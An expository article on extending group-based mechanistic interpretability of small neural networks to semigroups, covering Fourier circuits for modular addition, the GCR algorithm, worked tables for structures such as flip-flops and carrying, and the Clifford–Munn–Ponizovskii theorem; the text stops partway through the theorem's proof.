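# Extending group-based interpretability of neural networks to semigroups and other non-invertible structures

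## How do networks multiply in a group, and where does the explanation need inverses?

Group-based interpretability studies how a small neural network multiplies two elements of a group, a system such as clock arithmetic in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm inside a trained network from its weights and internal activity. The main tool in group-based work is group Fourier analysis, which breaks a function on a group into simple periodic pieces. Two 2023 papers reported such pieces inside networks that had learned clock addition or the composition of permutations.

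Many operations that networks learn have no inverses. Multiplying by 0 loses the other factor, taking the maximum of 7 and a smaller number loses the smaller number, and writing a 1 into a memory cell erases the old content. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a general algorithm for groups in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They mentioned operations without inverses as a possible extension but added that there is "no equivalent of representation theory for semigroups". Finite semigroups do have a representation theory, and A. H. Clifford, W. D. Munn and I. S. Ponizovskii had worked out its central theorem by the 1950s. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to networks trained on modular multiplication. How much of the group method carries over depends on where it relies on inverses.

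### Groups, semigroups and their matrices

A semigroup is a set with an associative operation, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc). For example, the numbers 0, 2 and 4 form a semigroup under multiplication modulo 8 (the remainder after dividing the product by 8), where 2 · 2 = 4 and 2 · 4 = 0. A monoid is a semigroup with an identity element, which leaves everything it multiplies unchanged. A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse. The numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, where the identity is 0 and the inverse of 2 is 3.

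The numbers 0 to 5 under multiplication modulo 6 form a monoid but not a group, since only 1 and 5 have inverses. The elements 0, 1, 3 and 4 are idempotents, meaning that each satisfies ee = e. For example, 4 · 4 = 16, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6. A group has only one idempotent, its identity, because multiplying both sides of ee = e by the inverse of e shows that e is the identity.

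A representation assigns a square matrix to each element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For addition modulo 5, the number x can be represented by a rotation of the plane by 72° times x, so adding numbers corresponds to composing rotations. In a representation of a semigroup, the matrices may be singular, meaning they have no inverse. For example, under multiplication modulo 6, sending odd numbers to 1 and even numbers to 0 gives a representation by 1 × 1 matrices, since a product is odd only when both factors are odd.

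A representation is irreducible if it sends at least one element to a non-zero matrix and preserves no non-zero subspace smaller than the whole space. The simplest is the trivial representation, which sends every element to the number 1. The rotations of the plane by multiples of 72° are also irreducible, because a turn of 72° moves every line through the origin. Over the complex numbers this representation splits into two one-dimensional pieces, but networks have real weights, so the two pieces appear together. The permutations of three objects, acting on space by shuffling its three coordinates, give a reducible representation because they preserve the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1). The character of a representation is the function that gives the trace of each element's matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. A rotation by an angle θ has character 2 cos θ, which reaches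 its maximum of 2 when the rotation does nothing.

These matrices supply the group Fourier transform. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, write it for a function f on a finite group G as

f̂(ρ) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g) ρ(g⁻¹), summed over all g in G.

Each irreducible representation ρ, of dimension d, thus receives a d × d matrix of coefficients. The inversion formula rebuilds the function exactly:

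f(g) = Σ d · tr( f̂(ρ) ρ(g) ), summed over the complex irreducible representations.

The transform loses no information, because the squares of the irreducible representations' dimensions add up to the number of group elements. For example, the group of 120 permutations of five objects has irreducible representations of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. For addition modulo p, the transform is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform, and the irreducible representations are frequencies. Frequencies are good coordinates for addition because shifting the input by c multiplies each complex wave by a constant, without mixing different waves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives this property in one line.

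### The modular-addition circuit

In the standard experiment, a network receives two group elements a and b and must predict their product ab. The inputs are arbitrary labels that carry no information about how the elements are related, such as that 4 comes after 3. The network trains on part of the multiplication table and is tested on the rest. Small networks often memorise the training entries early and then, much later and rather suddenly, get the unseen entries right, a pattern known as grokking.

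Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took one such network apart. It was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, trained on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. The algorithm they found has these steps:

- The embedding, the table that turns each input label into a vector, holds the values cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and likewise for b, at a few frequencies w = 2πk/113.
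- The middle layers combine them into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) by the addition formulas of trigonometry.
- The readout, the last step of a network, which turns internal features into a score for each possible answer, gives the candidate c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)) and adds these scores over the frequencies.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c = a+b. With a single frequency, the best wrong candidate scores almost as high, at cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Several frequencies together separate the right answer more clearly, because their cosines all peak there and largely cancel elsewhere. This network used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

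Sums of the predicted cosines explained 95% of the variance of the scores, and interventions on the network also supported the explanation. When Nanda and colleagues deleted every Fourier component of the scores outside the key frequencies, the network's loss (its error measure) fell by 70%. When they removed from the last hidden layer the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly. The same measurements, taken over the training run, showed that the circuit formed gradually between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while test performance stayed flat. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) eliminated the memorised solution. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes grokking this way.

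The trigonometric formula describes the network's computation well on actual pairs of numbers, but less accurately between them. Ideal multiplication of complex numbers, which adds their angles, takes small circles to small circles. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) varied the released network's inputs continuously and measured how far each frequency's internal map squashes circles into ellipses. On their scale, ideal multiplication scores 0 and a random bilinear map has a median of 1; the five trained maps had medians between 0.30 and 0.45. At frequency 42, the map reversed orientation at about a fifth of the sampled points. The network still gets all 12,769 sums right, and the distortion had almost no relation to how far the correct answer scored above the others.

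### Group composition via representations

Chughtai and colleagues recognised the trigonometric circuit as a special case. The sines and cosines at one frequency are the entries of a rotation matrix, and the rotation matrices are an irreducible representation of addition modulo 113. Any finite group has irreducible representations, so the same procedure should work for any finite group. They called it Group Composition via Representations, or GCR:

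1. Map the inputs a and b to matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character of abc⁻¹.

If c is the right answer, then abc⁻¹ is the identity, where the character is largest. If the representation is faithful, meaning that different elements have different matrices, only the right answer reaches this maximum.

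For addition modulo 5 with a = 2 and b = 4, at frequency 1, the matrix of 2 is a rotation by 144° and the matrix of 4 is a rotation by 288°. Their product is a rotation by 432°, or equivalently 72°, which is the matrix of 1. To score a candidate c, the readout rotates this product back by 72° times c and takes the trace. The table also shows the contribution of a second frequency, which doubles every angle.

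| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle left over at frequency 1 | 72° | 0° | 288° | 216° | 144° |
| Score at frequency 1 | 0.62 | **2.00** | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −1.62 | **2.00** | −1.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum of both | −1.00 | **4.00** | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

One frequency already puts the peak at c = 1, the correct answer, because 2 + 4 = 6, which is 1 modulo 5. Using both frequencies puts every wrong candidate at the same level. In a trained network, the wrong candidates may not all be level. For a two-layer network whose neurons square their input, He and colleagues find smaller "ghost" peaks at a + a and b + b, half as high as the correct peak when measured from the common background. In this example, they would fall on 4 and 3.

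The main test of GCR used permutations of five objects, where the order of multiplication matters and the matrices are larger than 2 × 2. Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the table of 14,400 products. The network used two of the six non-trivial irreducible representations. One was the sign, which sends a permutation to +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number, and the other was the four-dimensional "standard" representation. The characters of these two explained 84.8% of the variance of the scores, and replacing the scores with that approximation lowered the test loss. Deleting the standard representation of ab from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

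The awkward step for a network is the multiplication, because its layers add inputs and then apply a simple nonlinearity, here the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. For the sign representation the solution is easy to read off. Some neurons respond when the signs of a and b agree, others when they differ, and the readout counts the former for an even product and the latter against it. With s and t standing for the two signs, this comes to

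ReLU(s+t) + ReLU(−s−t) − ReLU(s−t) − ReLU(t−s) = 2st.

For larger matrices Chughtai and colleagues could recover ρ(ab) from the hidden layer but did not trace the multiplication neuron by neuron.

GCR provably gives correct answers, but the claim that networks use it is empirical, and the proof does not settle which representations a given network will learn. Across 50 training runs on the same group, networks learned different representations, and different numbers of them, but never the six-dimensional one. Later theory explains some of this. He et al. proved that training their two-layer network from a random start drives each neuron, with probability one, to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. Their theorem uses an approximation to the loss that holds while the network's outputs are small, and it assumes training on the complete table, so it does not explain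 why a network gets unseen entries right. For longer products, *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that networks learn the Fourier features one at a time, in order of importance.

Researchers still dispute the group account. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the "Clock", the usual name for Nanda and colleagues' circuit, does not occur naturally in trained networks. Other researchers explain networks trained on permutations using cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group, instead of representations.

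### Four uses of invertibility

The explanation relies on inverses in the readout, in splitting representations into irreducible ones, in choosing orthogonal matrices, and in dividing energy among frequencies. The readout uses them explicitly. The other three steps rely on the fact that multiplying every element of a finite group by a fixed element h only reorders the elements, because h⁻¹ undoes the multiplication. An average over the group therefore stays the same when h shifts every term. This can fail in a semigroup. For example, multiplying 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by 2 modulo 6 gives 0, 2, 4, 0, 2, 4. The small semigroup calculations in the rest of this section are deductions from the definitions, not published findings about networks.

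To score a candidate answer c, the readout uses the matrix of c⁻¹, which must be among the network's weights. Chen and colleagues point out that 5 has no inverse modulo 165, so the network cannot store this matrix for the candidate 5. No other element can replace the missing inverse, because a product and one factor may not determine the other factor. Modulo 15, for example, both 4 · 3 and 14 · 3 equal 12. Inverting the matrix of c doesn't solve the problem either, because that matrix may be singular. In the odd-even representation modulo 6, for example, the matrix of 2 is 0. GCR still covers products of invertible elements, but it fails if any possible answer has no inverse.

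**Every representation splits into irreducible ones.** GCR can therefore treat a network as a sum of separate circuits, one for each irreducible representation. Maschke's theorem guarantees this splitting. *Introduction to representation theory* (2009) proves the theorem by showing that every invariant subspace W has an invariant complement. The usual construction takes any projection P onto W and averages ρ(g)Pρ(g⁻¹) over the group. The average is still a projection onto W, and it commutes with every matrix of the representation, so the vectors it sends to zero form the complement.

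For a general semigroup, a preserved subspace may have no preserved partner. For example, the integers modulo 4 under multiplication have a representation that sends 1 and 3 to the 2 × 2 identity matrix, 0 to the zero matrix, and 2 to the matrix that takes (x, y) to (y, 0). The products match because 2 · 2 = 0 and applying the last matrix twice gives zero. All four matrices preserve the horizontal axis. Any other line through the origin contains a point (x, 1), which the matrix for 2 moves to (1, 0), off the line. The plane is therefore reducible but does not split into two preserved lines.

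For some semigroups, every representation does split. This depends on the semigroup algebra, which consists of all formal complex combinations of the elements, multiplied by extending the semigroup's operation. *Completely reducible sets* (2012) shows that every representation splits if this algebra is semisimple, meaning that its irreducible representations describe it fully. The algebra of a finite inverse monoid is semisimple, and *Inverse Monoid Topological Quantum Field Theories and Open-Closed Grand Canonical Symmetric Orbifolds* (2025) relies on this fact. Each element of an inverse monoid behaves like a partial one-to-one map, and a unique partner undoes it on its range. The integers modulo 6 form an inverse monoid under multiplication, unlike the integers modulo 4.

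**The matrices can be chosen to be orthogonal, so that characters peak at the identity.** An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths. To make all the matrices of a group orthogonal, one redefines the squared length of a vector v as the average of the squared lengths of ρ(g)v over the group, then changes coordinates to match. The eigenvalues of each matrix then have absolute value 1, so the trace of a d × d matrix can equal d only if the matrix is the identity. Chughtai and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the fact that some power of every group element is the identity.

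No change of coordinates can make a singular matrix preserve lengths, because the matrix sends some nonzero vector to zero. The peak at the identity partly remains. In a finite monoid the powers of an element eventually repeat, so every eigenvalue is either 0 or has absolute value 1, and no character of an irreducible representation exceeds its value at the identity. But when ab has no inverse, no element z satisfies abz = 1, so the readout cannot use this peak to identify the right answer.

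**Energy can be divided among frequencies.** Much of the evidence for these circuits consists of percentages. Chughtai and colleagues found that the sign representation accounts for 6.95% of one embedding matrix and the standard representation for 93.0%. Such percentages add up to a whole because the matrix entries of different irreducible representations of a group are orthogonal as functions on the group, so the squared size, or energy, of a function is the sum of the energies of its parts. Even for a group, the percentages are misleading when two sets of features overlap. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares the Clock with a rival circuit, the "Pizza", whose scores also depend on the difference between a and b. The features of either circuit explain 81% of the variance of an artificial example of the other.

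In a semigroup, the irreducible representations can overlap in the same way. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 form a monoid under maximum. The functions "x is at most 1" and "x is at most 2", equal to 1 when true and 0 when false, are both irreducible representations, since the maximum of two numbers is within a bound exactly when both numbers are. Even after the usual step of subtracting each function's mean, the second function accounts for 25% of the energy of the first. A network feature equal to "x is at most 1" would therefore count as 100% the first representation and 25% the second. This overlap occurs even though the monoid is an inverse monoid and all its representations split into irreducible ones.

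A coarser measurement does extend to semigroups. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) tracks a "Fourier fraction", the share of the energy in a network's hidden features that depends only on the sum a + b. It is computed by averaging each feature over all pairs with the same sum. In any finite semigroup, the same average can be taken over pairs with the same product. This measures how much of a feature depends on the product alone, but does not give a way to divide that part among the irreducible representations.

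## Which learned computations have no group behind them?

The multiplication table of a finite operation shows whether its elements have inverses. Multiplying a group by one of its elements only reorders it, so every row and every column of a group's table is a rearrangement of all the elements. Addition modulo 3 passes this test:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
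| **2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Maximum on the numbers 1, 2 and 3 fails it:

| max | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **2** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **3** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An associative operation on a finite set is a group exactly when its table passes this test. Associativity is harder to check because it involves triples of elements. Relabelling the rows, the columns or the answers never removes a repeated entry, so it cannot turn a failing table into a group table. The tables and calculations below without a cited source are derived from the definitions.

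### Multiplication modulo a composite number

A composite number is a product of smaller whole numbers, such as 4 = 2 · 2. Modulo a composite number, two non-zero numbers can have the product 0. Mathematicians call such numbers zero divisors. Modulo 4, the only one is 2:

| × | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

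The rows of 1 and 3 are rearrangements, but the row of 2 contains only 0 and 2. In general, if a and the modulus n have greatest common divisor d, multiplying by a sends d inputs to each answer it can produce. For example, multiplying by 15 modulo 165 leaves only 11 possible answers, each from 15 inputs.

Under multiplication modulo n, some numbers that have no inverse in the full set have one within a smaller set. Chen and colleagues sort the numbers modulo n by their greatest common divisor with n and test whether a transformer uses the resulting sets. Modulo 6, the sets are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}, and each is a group under multiplication. The identity of {2, 4} is 4, since 4 · 2 = 8, which is 2 modulo 6. The number 2 is its own inverse in that set, because 2 · 2 = 4. All the sets are groups if no square larger than 1 divides n, which is true of about 60.8% of positive integers. When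 n is 4, the set {2} is not a group, because 2 · 2 is 0 modulo 4, which is outside the set.

### Maximum, AND, union and greatest common divisor

A semilattice is a commutative semigroup in which every element is idempotent. Maximum is an example, since the maximum of 7 and 7 is 7. So are AND on truth values, union of sets, and greatest common divisor. Researchers have trained networks on both maximum and greatest common divisor. On the four divisors of 6, the greatest common divisor has this table:

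| gcd | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the table of greatest common divisors for 1, 2, 3 and 6, only the row for 6, the identity, is a rearrangement of the four numbers. Union on the subsets of {x, y} has the same table, with 6 standing for the empty set, 2 for {x}, 3 for {y} and 1 for {x, y}. The maximum of two numbers is always one of the two, but the greatest common divisor of 2 and 3 is 1.

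Unlike multiplication modulo 6, a semilattice contains no group with more than one element, because every element of a semilattice is idempotent and a group has only one idempotent. Taking the maximum is a semilattice operation, so once a running maximum reaches 7, no later input can lower it.

### Overwriting a memory cell

The flip-flop is a monoid of three operations on a one-bit memory. "Keep" leaves the bit alone, while "write 0" and "write 1" set it to 0 and 1 respectively. Multiplying two operations means performing one and then the other. In the table, the row gives the earlier operation and the column the later one.

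| First ↓, then → | keep | write 0 | write 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **keep** | keep | write 0 | write 1 |
| **write 0** | write 0 | write 0 | write 1 |
| **write 1** | write 1 | write 0 | write 1 |

In a flip-flop, any operation followed by "write 0" has the same effect as "write 0" alone, because a write erases the stored value. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) points out that standard flip-flop tests therefore cannot measure whether a network can recover an earlier state.

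Every element of the flip-flop is idempotent, as in a semilattice, but order matters because "write 0" followed by "write 1" leaves a 1, while the reverse order leaves a 0. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) identifies the flip-flop as the smallest monoid that is neither commutative nor invertible. Two elements are too few, because the only two-element monoids are addition modulo 2 and AND, which are both commutative. The paper's table has the later operation in its rows, so it is the transpose of the one here. The only groups inside the flip-flop have one element each. Each of its irreducible representations gives both writes the same matrix, which limits what these representations can explain about a memory.

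### Carrying in column addition

The carry in ordinary column addition is a flip-flop. Each column receives a carry of 0 or 1 from its right and passes a carry to its left. The two digits in the column determine how the incoming carry affects the outgoing one:

| Sum of the two digits | Outgoing carry | Flip-flop operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | always 0 (no carry) | write 0 |
| 9 | same as the incoming carry (pass on) | keep |
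| 10 to 18 | always 1 (new carry) | write 1 |

In 555 + 446, the rightmost digits, 5 and 6, add to 11, so that column writes a carry of 1. The next two columns each add to 9, so they keep the carry they receive. The three columns combined are therefore a "write 1" operation, and the final carry is the leading 1 in the answer, 1001.

The same division works in any base p, where the boundary case is a pair of digits that sum to p − 1. *Cascade-free sequences, dispersion index, and state avoidance for stateful digit-wise operations* (Moj, 2026) counts the digit pairs of each kind. In base 10, 45 of the 100 pairs write a carry of 0, 10 keep the incoming carry, and 45 write a carry of 1. Carrying uses three of the four functions from one bit to one bit, leaving out only negation, which swaps 0 and 1.

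Circuit designers have long used this structure under other names. *A Logarithmic-Depth Quantum Carry-Lookahead Adder* (Draper, Kutin and colleagues, 2008) gives a table for combining the three cases, called kill, propagate and generate. Replacing these names with "write 0", "keep" and "write 1" gives the same table as the flip-flop. Because the operation is associative, a circuit can combine neighbouring columns in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of digits. *Rotation-Optimal Noncommutative Prefix Scans in Bit-Reversed Homomorphic Layouts* (2026) notes that borrowing in subtraction works the same way.

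Trained networks also appear to distinguish the three cases. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both. They analyzed accurate models and derived an algorithm that labels each digit pair 0, 1 or U (uncertain). To combine two labels, the algorithm takes the higher digit's label unless it is U, in which case it takes the lower digit's label. This is flip-flop multiplication, with U as "keep".

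An automated search found all the parts of the algorithm in each of the 27 accurate models that could add. In a five-digit model, keeping only the 48 of 152 nodes (network components at particular positions) that the search had identified preserved 94% of the original accuracy. Random sets of 48 nodes preserved none. An earlier one-layer model recorded only whether a digit pair produced a carry by itself. It had no "uncertain" case, so it answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001.

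In closer tests on four models, each digit's carry appeared as a two-valued signal, and the networks resolved chains of nines only around the point where they wrote the answer. The evidence supports the three cases and the rule for combining them, but it does not show that the networks use matrices of a representation.

Whether addition involves a flip-flop depends on how a network receives the numbers. Addition modulo 1000 is a group, so a network that receives each number as a single symbol could use rotations. A network that receives separate digits must also handle carries. *Digital Finite Group Theory* (2026) splits integer addition into a group operation, which adds each pair of digits modulo the base, and a carry part, which contains all the interaction between positions.

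### Partial permutations and capped addition

A partial permutation is a one-to-one map that may be undefined for some objects. On a conveyor belt with positions 1, 2 and 3, a forward shift moves the item at 1 to 2 and the item at 2 to 3, and drops the item at 3. A backward shift then returns the two remaining items to their original positions, but not the dropped one. Each shift undoes the other only for the items that stay on the belt.

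The 34 partial permutations of three positions, including the one that drops everything, form an inverse monoid. Six of them are ordinary permutations of all three positions and form a group. The permutations of any smaller set of positions, with the other positions dropped, also form a group.

Capped addition stops at a maximum value instead of wrapping around, like a counter that sticks at its highest number. With a cap of 3, the table is:

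| Capped + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

This operation is commutative, but it is not a semilattice because 1 + 1 = 2. Repeatedly adding 1 gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and never returns to 1. In a finite group, repeatedly combining an element with itself leads back to that element, so 1 belongs to no group inside this monoid, and neither does 2. The only groups inside it are {0} and {3}. The number 2 under multiplication modulo 4 behaves similarly, since its powers are 2, 0, 0, 0.

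A related example is the "gridworld" in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), a line of positions with the inputs "move left if possible" and "move right if possible". With only right moves, it performs capped addition. With both inputs, order matters at the ends. From the rightmost position, left then right returns to that position, while right then left ends one step away. The gridworld still contains only one-element groups, because moves can merge two positions but never reverse their order, so no sequence of moves can make positions trade places.

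### The state changes of an automaton

An automaton is a machine with finitely many states in which each input acts as a function from states to states. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) defines an automaton's transition monoid as the set of all functions that sequences of inputs can produce, including the empty sequence, which changes nothing. The flip-flop is the transition monoid of a one-bit memory. Every finite monoid, and so every monoid in this catalogue, is the transition monoid of an automaton whose states are the monoid's elements.

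The transition monoid is a group exactly when every input permutes the states. If even one input sends two states to the same state, inverses are missing, though smaller groups may survive. For example, adding the operation "toggle", which swaps 0 and 1, to the flip-flop gives all four functions from one bit to one bit:

| First ↓, then → | keep | toggle | write 0 | write 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
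| **keep** | keep | toggle | write 0 | write 1 |
| **toggle** | toggle | keep | write 0 | write 1 |
| **write 0** | write 0 | write 1 | write 0 | write 1 |
| **write 1** | write 1 | write 0 | write 0 | write 1 |

The whole table fails the test, but "keep" and "toggle" form a group of two elements in its upper left corner.

A group can also appear only when inputs are combined. *Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs* (Dehghani, 2026) analyses a simplified brain circuit in which two populations of neurons compete and a shared pool inhibits both. The model has eight states and four inputs, which generate a transition monoid of 326 elements. Repeating any single input always leads to a state that no longer changes. But balanced input followed by input to the first population reduces the eight states to two and swaps them. The first population has won in both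 of these states, and the inhibitory pool is active in only one. The swap gives a two-element group, which a search of the individual inputs would miss.

Cascades of flip-flops and finite simple groups (groups that do not break down into smaller ones) can simulate any finite automaton. This is the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which Liu and colleagues discuss.

### Operations that are groups after relabelling

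Multiplication modulo a prime fails the table test only because of 0. The non-zero numbers form a group, and relabelling them turns their multiplication into addition. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 with exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Each number's new label is its exponent, called its discrete logarithm. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5, which is 1 modulo 4. The product is therefore 2¹ = 2, which agrees with 3 · 4 = 12 ≡ 2 modulo 5.

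Without this relabelling, a simple circuit can look complicated. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* that networks trained on multiplication modulo 97 used all frequencies about equally, unlike networks trained on addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer on the non-zero numbers modulo 113 and saw the same flat spectrum. The network was adding exponents modulo 112, so only four frequencies stood out once Nguyen reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm. In the new order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency, compared with none in the original order.

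Subtraction modulo a prime passes the table test but is not associative. Modulo 7, for example, (5 − 3) − 1 = 1, while 5 − (3 − 1) = 3. Since a − b = a + (−b), the subtraction table is the addition table with its columns reordered. To compute subtraction, the trigonometric circuit for addition only has to reverse the sign of b's sine.

Networks seem to use part of this connection. Furuta and colleagues found that subtraction produces embeddings with a few strong frequencies, much like those for addition. Freezing the embedding from a network trained on either operation sped up learning of the other. But the later layers' map to the scores was biased towards cosines, and frozen later layers from a subtraction network did not transfer even to a new network learning subtraction. Fourier analysis therefore works for the embedding, but the relabelling does not show that the rest of the network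 uses the addition circuit.

Some operations are defined using a group but are not group multiplication. *Learning words in groups* (2025) studies expressions in a, b and their inverses, such as subtraction, written ab⁻¹. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) includes conjugation, aba⁻¹, among its tasks. When b is the identity, conjugation gives the identity for every a, so its table fails the test and no relabelling can fix it. However, the inverses and representations of the underlying group are still available.

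Other non-associative operations have no such connection to a group. The smallest tables that pass the test but cannot be relabelled into group tables have five elements. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) extends grokking experiments to multiplication that need not be associative. Semigroup theory does not cover non-associative operations. Matrix multiplication is associative, so no representation of a non-associative operation can give every element its own matrix.

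In the table below, a "one-element group" is a single idempotent, which every finite semigroup contains.

| Operation | Group property lost | Groups inside |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo a composite number | Inverses of numbers that share a factor with the modulus | Yes, such as {1, 5} and {2, 4} modulo 6 |
| Maximum, AND, union, greatest common divisor | Inverses of everything except an identity | One-element groups only |
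| Flip-flop and carrying | Inverses of both writes | One-element groups only |
| Partial permutations | Inverses of maps that drop an object | Yes, the permutations of each set of objects |
| Capped addition | Inverses of everything except 0 | One-element groups only |
| State changes of an automaton | Inverses of inputs that merge states | Depends on the automaton |
| Multiplication modulo a prime | Inverse of 0 | Yes, all the non-zero numbers |
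| Subtraction modulo an odd prime | Associativity | Becomes addition after relabelling b as −b |

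## What are the irreducible representations of a semigroup?

The groups inside a finite semigroup determine its irreducible representations. The semigroup's elements are divided into J-classes, and one group is chosen from each J-class that contains any. By the Clifford–Munn–Ponizovskii theorem, the irreducible representations of the semigroup correspond one to one with those of the chosen groups. Clifford (1942) dealt with semigroups that have only one J-class. Munn (1955, 1957) and Ponizovskii (1956) independently showed that every irreducible representation of a finite semigroup belongs to a single J-class, which reduces the general case to groups. *On the irreducible representations of a finite semigroup* (Ganyushkin, Mazorchuk and Steinberg, 2007) gives a short proof that uses only standard algebra. The uncited calculations below are deductions from the theorem and the definitions.

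### J-classes and maximal subgroups

An element a of a semigroup leads to an element b if b equals a, xa, ay or xay for some elements x and y. Two elements belong to the same J-class if each leads to the other. In a group, every element leads to every other, so there is only one J-class. In other semigroups, multiplication can lose information, and *Sandwich cellularity and a version of cell theory* (Tubbenhauer, 2022) describes these classes as a way to keep track of the loss. One J-class lies below another if multiplication leads from the second to the first but not back.

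Under multiplication modulo 6, the J-classes are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. The class {1, 5} is at the top, {0} is at the bottom, and {2, 4} and {3} are between them. These middle two are not comparable, because the multiples of 2 modulo 6 are 0, 2 and 4, while the multiples of 3 are 0 and 3.

A J-class is regular if it contains an idempotent. Ganyushkin and colleagues list an equivalent condition, that some product of two elements of the class is also in the class. Under multiplication modulo 4, the J-class {2} is not regular, because its only product is 2 · 2 = 0.

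Each idempotent e is the identity of a largest group inside the semigroup, called its maximal subgroup. This group consists of the elements x that satisfy ex = xe = x and have a local inverse, which is an element y satisfying ey = ye = y and xy = yx = e. For example, under multiplication modulo 6, the maximal subgroup with identity 4 is {2, 4}. A J-class can contain several idempotents, but their maximal subgroups are all isomorphic, so the theorem needs only one of them.

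A J-class can be drawn as a grid. Two elements share a column if left multiplication leads from each to the other, and they share a row if right multiplication does. Every row meets every column in a box. Everitt (2019), in *The sympathetic sceptic's guide to semigroup representations*, explains that a box is a maximal subgroup if it contains an idempotent, and that every box has as many elements as the maximal subgroup. A regular J-class with r rows, c columns and a maximal subgroup of m elements therefore has rcm elements. In a commutative semigroup, left and right multiplication agree, so the grid has only one box.

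### The theorem

The apex of an irreducible representation is the lowest J-class that the representation does not send to zero. Everitt remarks that "trough" would probably be a better name. The representation assigns a non-zero matrix to every element that can be multiplied to give an element of the apex, and the zero matrix to every other element.

The theorem makes three claims about a finite semigroup:

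- Every irreducible representation has exactly one apex, and the apex is a regular J-class.
- The irreducible representations with a given apex correspond one to one to the irreducible representations of a maximal subgroup in that J-class.
- An idempotent e of the apex gives the correspondence, because its matrix projects the whole space onto a smaller space where the maximal subgroup of e acts.

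For example, the odd-even representation modulo 6 sends the elements of {1, 5} and {3} to 1, and those of {2, 4} and {0} to 0, so its apex is {3}. The maximal subgroup in {3} has one element, so its only irreducible representation is the trivial one.

The theorem also gives the number of irreducible representations. Over the complex numbers, a commutative group has as many irreducible representations as elements. Modulo 6, the four maximal subgroups have 2, 2, 1 and 1 elements, so there are six irreducible representations, as many as there are numbers. Modulo 4, there are only three for the four numbers, two from the group {1, 3} and one from {0}. The J-class {2} adds none because it is not regular.

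### Why the theorem holds

Let V be the space on which an irreducible representation acts, and let sv be the matrix of s applied to a vector v. The proof has four steps.

Let J be a lowest J-class among those that the representation does not send to zero. This J is called the **apex**. Let JV be the span of the vectors jv, for all j in J and v in V. Multiplying j on the left by any element of the semigroup gives either another element of J or an element below J, which acts as zero. The semigroup therefore preserves JV. Since JV is not zero and V is irreducible, JV is all of V.

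Now take an element s that does not lead to J. For any j in J, the product sj cannot lie in J, so it lies below J and acts as zero. Thus s sends JV, which is all of V, to zero, so J is the apex. If J were not regular, every product of two of its elements would lie below J, so J would also send JV = V to zero, contradicting the choice of J.

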